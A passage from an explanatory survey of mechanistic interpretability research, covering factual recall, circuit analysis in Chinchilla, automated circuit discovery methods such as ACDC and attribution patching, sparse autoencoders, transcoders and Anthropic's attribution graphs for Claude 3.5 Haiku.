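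3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the model's answer for 68.2% of prompts, meaning that the answer was the top token in that layer's output. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention must be selecting it rather than just passing on the most prominent token. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of some head directly linked the subject to the answer, which suggests that attention heads store facts too. Geva and colleagues therefore locate factual memory in both early MLP layers and attention heads, which is a wider distribution than Meng and colleagues proposed. Their account does not cover the roughly one third of prompts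 with no such extraction, and they tested only prompts the model answered correctly.

None of this explains how an MLP layer turns a name into facts about that person. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023). They studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They isolated the lookup in five MLP layers, which identified the right sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They ruled out some simple hypotheses about how these layers work, but thought they had mostly failed to reverse engineer them.

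In a later post in the series, Google DeepMind's team considers how pure memorisation limits the possible explanations of factual recall. Someone who knows the rules of addition can add two numbers they have never added before, but they can't work out an athlete's sport from the sports of a thousand others. A model's lookup of such facts may therefore have no meaningful intermediate steps for an analyst to find.

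### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-2 small. Using MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, they studied how the model finds the letter of the right answer once it has identified the content. Smaller Chinchilla models can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The largest model scored 68% on letters.

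Forty-five components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the logits. Copying the activations of all 45 from a run with a different right answer shifted most of the model's performance to that answer. The most interesting components are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Before they act, other heads bring information about the right answer's content to the final position.

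Each answer's letter label comes before the answer itself, so the causal mask prevents the letter's position from holding information about that answer. A correct-letter head therefore can't just attend to a label marked "right". Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the head's query encodes something like "third item in the list", and that the keys encode each label's place in the list.

They found that three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve performance. That number is unsurprising, because four labels can differ in at most three independent directions once their average is removed. The more informative findings are that queries and keys share these directions and that discarding the rest didn't reduce performance.

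Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. If the directions encode only an item's place, they should also work with other labels. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but more weakly. With the numbers 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the mechanism as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only approximately right.

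The study covers only the last part of the computation and doesn't address how Chinchilla determines the correct answer. The measurements were also noisy. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They concluded that existing methods work on a model of this size, but that finding and classifying the components by hand takes so much labour that future work should automate it.

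## Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who trace circuits by hand mostly follow the same routine. The researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide what to count as a node. Then they patch repeatedly, which is slow but can be done by a program, until they have removed every node and edge that the behaviour doesn't need.

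The number of possible patches grows quickly with the number of components. Each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers can feed every later one, and a head receives its queries, keys and values through separate edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Dividing a model into finer nodes increases the number of patches much further. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion nodes on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron counts separately at each position. Patching them one at a time would take as many runs of the model.

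### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues came from University College London, Cambridge and the research organisation FAR AI, and did part of the work at Redwood Research. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the node nearest the output that the search has not yet covered, and pick one edge into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, leaving all previously deleted edges corrupted too, and run the model.
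3. Compare the output probabilities with the intact model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

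This was one of ACDC's better results. To compare methods more generally, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured the share of a known circuit's edges that each method recovered and the share of other edges it wrongly included. They summarised the two rates as an area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than using KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 (below chance) using each task's own metric.

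The choice of metric also affects which heads the search can find. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search for components that keep the logit difference high will discard it. ACDC missed these heads with that metric, and found them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

Because ACDC deletes edges permanently, its result can depend on the order in which it tests them, as it did in the team's induction experiments. If two edges carry the same information and either one is enough, ACDC deletes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but omits the backup. Testing each edge separately in the intact model would miss both.

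Conmy and colleagues also adapted an older method, subnetwork probing, which gives each component an adjustable mask and trains all the masks at once to preserve the model's output with as few active components as possible. With the KL divergence, it scored 0.82 on IOI and 0.81 on greater-than, slightly lower than ACDC.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, and a new threshold means a new search. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate:

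$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here *a* is the activation under test and *L* is the metric. The gradient $\partial L/\partial a$ measures how fast the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all activations. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of every possible patch from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass.

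The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one. As an invented example, take a head that divides its attention between two positions. Let *s* be the score of the right position minus that of the wrong one, and let the logit difference be 4 times the attention on the right position:

$$L = \frac{4}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

If *s* is 0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, patching it lowers the logit difference by 0.98. The gradient at the clean value is 0.94, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.94, close to the actual drop.

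Now suppose *s* is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, the head already puts almost all its attention on the right position, so a slight change in *s* makes almost no difference (the attention is saturated). The gradient is only 0.0013, so the predicted drop is 10 × 0.0013, or about 0.01. The real drop is 3.52, so the method gives a vital connection a score near zero.

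In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Conmy's earlier paper had tested a nearly identical formula on whole components, where it did worse than ACDC, so much of the improvement seems to come from scoring edges instead.

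This result is odd because EAP approximates the kind of patching that ACDC carries out, and the approximation was inaccurate. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, and they recommend this approach.

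### Repairing the estimate

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, at the University of Amsterdam and the Technion in Israel, borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients from research on saliency maps. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{input } = \, x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')}.$$

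Here *x* and *x′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With *m* = 5, the model runs on inputs that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. These blends don't correspond to any real text, but a saturated part of the model usually has a large gradient at some point between the corrupted and clean inputs.

In the saturated example, we can apply the same idea to *s* directly. The gradients at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 1, 0.42, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.001. Their average is 0.30, which gives a predicted drop of 3.0. This is still too small, but the earlier estimate was too small by a factor of more than 200.

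Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric. Ordinary attribution patching can't use it, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum possible value, so every gradient at that point is zero.

Google DeepMind's AtP\* handles saturated attention differently. When the patch affects a query or a key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example, attention on the right position falls from 0.9997 to 0.119. Multiplying this change by the gradient of 4 gives 3.52, the exact answer. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, attribution patching had missed important queries and keys, many of which changed attention a great deal when patched. The correction recovered many of the missed queries and keys.

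AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, ten times too small. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −4.5 gives an estimate of 5, so the neuron no longer looks negligible. This correction helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

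For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Scores | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | edges | 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC, one threshold | edges | up to 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | edges | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | edges | 6 | 5 |
| AtP\* | nodes | under 4 | 13 |

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which nodes to patch first. Patching the highest-ranked nodes exposes any whose effects were overestimated. Nodes ranked too low are a bigger problem, because nobody will patch them. To check for these, the researcher can patch random groups of the remaining nodes and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the search could have missed. Researchers are still studying errors in the estimates themselves. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), for example, proposes a second-order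 correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes as well as its value.

### Comparing the methods

Hand-made circuits may be wrong or incomplete, so recovering one is a doubtful test of a search method. Hanna and colleagues instead compared the faithfulness of the circuits that EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching found on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task and at least 0.2 on a task where the model names the country a capital belongs to.

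On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. It had also selected many heads without selecting any edges into them, and a head that receives no clean input contributes nothing. At 100 or 200 edges, pruning these heads left the circuit empty.

On IOI, however, neither EAP nor EAP-IG did well with the logit difference as the metric. Their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates also weren't consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges better.

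Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The more nodes two circuits shared, the more faithful they tended to be on each other's tasks (a correlation of 0.86), but moderate overlap was a poor predictor of this faithfulness. For example, the circuit for capitals and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap (intersection over union) of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of 0.2 on categories.

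Comparisons like these are hard to combine when each paper chooses its own tasks and metrics. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) built a shared test, *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), with four tasks and five models. For circuits, entrants submit importance scores or a series of circuits of different sizes. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores higher if it finds the most important connections first. Attribution methods and methods that train masks did best, although subnetwork probing, which also trains masks, had done worse than ACDC two years earlier.

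A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable inside a model's activations. The best method was a supervised search for directions, based on the causal-abstraction work described earlier. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies that worked especially well for finding circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. This suggests that much of the error in individual rankings is noise.

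Rankings of discovery methods can also depend on how the evaluator removes the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs cite a result in which a different type of ablation reversed the ranking. Their library, CircuitKIT (2026), puts 13 discovery algorithms behind one interface so that researchers can evaluate them in the same way. They recommend EAP-IG as the default, and have tested only six of the 13 algorithms across several model families and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2.

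### Grouping the prompts before the search

All of these algorithms average over a set of prompts that a researcher has chosen and return one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), from George Mason University and Tel Aviv University, question whether the prompts in such a set share a mechanism. They mixed addition with an unrelated task, entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box.

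They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture looks as good as the specialised ones, although each specialised circuit fails on the other task. It does so because the search merged two circuits into one. About 15% of its edges were also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the entity-binding circuit only, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The faithfulness score did not reveal the merger. Such mergers are probably easier because these circuits are large, as 5% of the model's edges, which number on the order of a million, is tens of thousands.

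The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, just one did, which could mean that the two mechanisms differ or that one contains the other. In the other seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

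Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching. They compute EAP-style scores for each prompt separately and record which edges account for 99% of the total. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar edges, and an existing method finds a circuit for each group. On a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

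The results were weaker within tasks. In all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the groups largely separated the variants, but different circuits clearly explained different variants in only four. Random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups within each task, because the algorithm otherwise created too many. Rai and colleagues describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

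### Searching without corrupted prompts

Eleven of CircuitKIT's 13 algorithms need a corrupted version of every prompt. Writing these is laborious because the original and corrupted prompts must usually have the same number of tokens for their activations to line up. The choice of corruption also affects which circuit the algorithm finds.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Alibaba's DAMO Academy, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and elsewhere, replace the corrupted prompt with noise in *IBCircuit*. Each component gets an adjustable gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

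$$\text{new activation} = \lambda \times \text{original} + (1-\lambda)\times \text{noise}.$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's normal activations. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the output close to the original model's while letting as little information as possible pass through them. This trade-off is the idea behind the "information bottleneck" that gives the method its name. Components whose gates stay open form the circuit.

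Because the gates are trained together, the search can account for interactions that one-at-a-time scores miss. But if two components do the same job, closing one of them reduces the information penalty, so backups may still disappear. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the heads of the IOI circuit better than ACDC and attribution patching, but it did worse than ACDC on the greater-than task. Bian and colleagues found that when the method selected edges instead of heads, its circuits outperformed those of ACDC and EAP on both tasks. The method also ran on GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, but the circuits compared there still had 30,000 to 70,000 edges.

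Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, use a spectral method with paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. They assume that rewording a sentence changes the details of the computation but not its core. For each of 100 sentences, they average the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over five paraphrases. They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to each layer's attention weights and MLP weights separately. The method picked out ten heads of the IOI circuit.

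Suppose a layer has just two weights, and the averaged gradients for three sentences are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0). The squares of these numbers add up to 50, and the first weight contributes 48 of that, or 96%. The method keeps enough directions to cover 95%, so it keeps the first and discards the second as noise. A head scores highly if it has a large share of the directions kept and the gradients in its layer point the same way from sentence to sentence.

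On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this method ranked heads about as well as the EAP family. Ranking them by the size of the same gradients was little better than chance, so the decomposition matters. The method still relies on a contrast in several tasks, where the loss is the logit difference and someone must choose a wrong answer. The tests of the resulting circuits also used corrupted prompts.

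Zhang and colleagues also compare the directions each head uses across tasks, and classify heads as universal, shared by a family of tasks or specific to one task. They assign heads 9.1 and 10.7 of GPT-2 small to number comparison. But head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which works on all kinds of ordinary text. In their measurements, the pair raises the score on the two number tasks by 0.32 and 0.40, but lowers it on IOI by 0.50, as a negative name mover would. Copy suppression might explain both effects, because a model that has just read "1732" should avoid repeating "32" as the year a war ended.

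## Tracing circuits through learned features

Automatic search can rank the heads and layers behind a behaviour, but researchers still have to work out what each one computes. This is hard because heads and layers often serve several purposes, and most neurons are polysemantic. From 2023 onwards, many researchers therefore used features learned by a second network as the nodes of their circuits. These features are easier to interpret, but using them means studying the model partly through an approximation of it.

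### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover that set. Their autoencoder computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\mathsf T} c,$$

where *x* is the activation vector, each row of *M* is one feature's direction, and each entry of *c* is the strength of one feature. Training minimises

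$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most entries of *c* to zero. Neither term specifies which features the autoencoder should learn.

The pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, shows how this can undo superposition. When one feature is active at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU outputs 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the other four. This removes the interference but makes the reconstruction about a third too weak. Many later autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it would return 1 for the active feature.

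Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on two Pythia models. To score a feature, they had a language model describe the text that activates it, then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In early layers, the learned features scored much higher than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, but this advantage nearly disappeared by the last layer. The scores were also modest, with the first five features in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

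Some features were nevertheless clear. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the logit for "s" as the next token more than the logit for any other token. Two others fired on apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Anthropic published similar results for a one-layer transformer a month later, and in May 2024 it extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

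### Sparse feature circuits

An autoencoder supplies nodes but no edges. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, connected the features with the gradient methods that others had developed for heads. They trained autoencoders on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer of Pythia-70M, and rewrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

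Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, $v_i$ is its direction, *b* is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct (1% to 15% of the variance). The equation is exact, so the researchers could treat each feature and error term as part of the model. They estimated the effect of each of these nodes with integrated gradients, kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold, and chose edges in a similar way.

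They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error node in the feature circuit is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

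Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

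The features were also useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was 61.9% accurate on a balanced set. Its circuit contained 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, often because they concerned gender. Removing those 55 raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining afterwards raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data. Removing 55 neurons instead raised accuracy to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced set to choose them.

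### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

The edges in these circuits depend on the prompt, because a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Patching might show that a "Polish surname" feature activates some later feature on one prompt, but not whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames do it too.

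Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, solved this by replacing the MLP layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer is then

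$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{activation of } i} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{decoder of } i \,\cdot\, \text{encoder of } j}.$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a virtual weight, as in path expansion. Applying the same calculation to token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, these tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky".

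Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. When the researchers inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

They also used the weights to predict what a feature detects. In one test, they chose a random feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and did not look at any text that activates it. They traced its connections back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations. The top examples, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess. This procedure guards against confirmation bias, since a researcher who has already seen the examples may notice only the connections that fit.

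Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than circuit and replaced MLP 10, which Hanna and colleagues had only partly explained, with a transcoder. Its most important features fire on start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. With fewer than 24 nodes, features reproduced the behaviour better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the complete transcoder didn't match the original layer.

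### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to whole models. Their attribution graphs show how features contribute to one chosen output token on one prompt.

They begin by training a **cross-layer transcoder**. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of features that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

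$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produces a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, Copenhagen features appear only in the first layer. However, the original model itself may use the longer chain, in which case the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

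The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 were active on a typical token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the **replacement model**. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard because the researchers included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors in early layers compound in later ones, and the replacement model often gives a different answer.

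The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an **error node**, a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply everything the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

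Freezing makes the connections between features linear, so each **edge** has a simple value:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight. This weight adds up every route from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to **prune** it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total going into the same node. Arranging these shares in a matrix *S*, it computes

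$$S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. For example, on a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. These features form one group because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

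Finally, researchers **intervene** in the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They often have to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero has too little effect. When attention is frozen, the effect along a direct edge will almost certainly match the graph, because the intervention uses the same weights. Researchers therefore learn mainly from the indirect effects on later features and the change in the model's answer.

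### A graph with three features

A made-up graph, with invented numbers, traces a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature is active at the word "Dallas", and "Texas" and "say Austin" features are active at the last token. An attention head at the last token gives the word "Dallas" a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector there unchanged. If the "Dallas" decoder is (1, 2) and the "Texas" encoder is (2, 0), their dot product is 2, and the virtual weight between the two features is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

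| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error node to "Texas" | constant | none | 1 |
| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Say Austin" to the logit of "Austin" | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

"Texas" receives 4 + 1 = 5 and "say Austin" receives 3 + 1 = 4. Both features have a threshold of 2, so JumpReLU passes these values on unchanged. Four fifths of the "Texas" activation comes from "Dallas", so "Dallas" supplies 2.4 of the input to "say Austin" through "Texas" and 1 directly, for a total of 3.4 out of 4, or 85%. The error node, which nobody can interpret, supplies the other 15%.

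Removing "Dallas" has a larger effect than we would expect from the 85% figure. "Texas" then receives only 1, below its threshold, so it switches off. "Say Austin" receives nothing, and its contribution to the logit drops from 6 to 0. If an experimenter removes "Dallas" but holds "Texas" at 5, "say Austin" falls only to 3 and contributes 4.5. Comparing the two experiments separates the effect of the route through "Texas" from the effect of the shortcut.

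### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains both an intermediate step and a memorised association. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

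Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce things that are not capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger interventions.

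### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, including "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit.

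Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature, the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often restructuring the sentence to reach it. This is strong evidence of planning, in the sense that a chosen ending shapes the line. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed them, or the model may not have planned.

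### Addition by parallel paths

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" leading to "about 92". Another path works out the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "ends in 5". The paths then recombine to select 95.

The digit features act like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term from each number, so its inputs *h* satisfy

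$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If a feature computed in a single step activates on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also activate on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it can't detect only sums of 5. The table entries first detect particular combinations, and later features group those with the same result.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph doesn't predict the exact effect of every change.

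Ameisen and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic, though the heuristics build on one another in stages. They also see a rough version of the trigonometric account in features whose activity repeats every 10 or 100 numbers. But some important features, such as one for answers that start with 95, can't be described simply with sines and cosines.

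The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text other than written sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, apparently because the year is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, as taught in schools, but the graph shows a different method.

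### The default "can't answer" circuit

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. "Can't answer" features are active by default when the model responds as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to output "basketball".

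When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model hallucinated, naming a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

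The analysis offers an explanation for one naturally occurring error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

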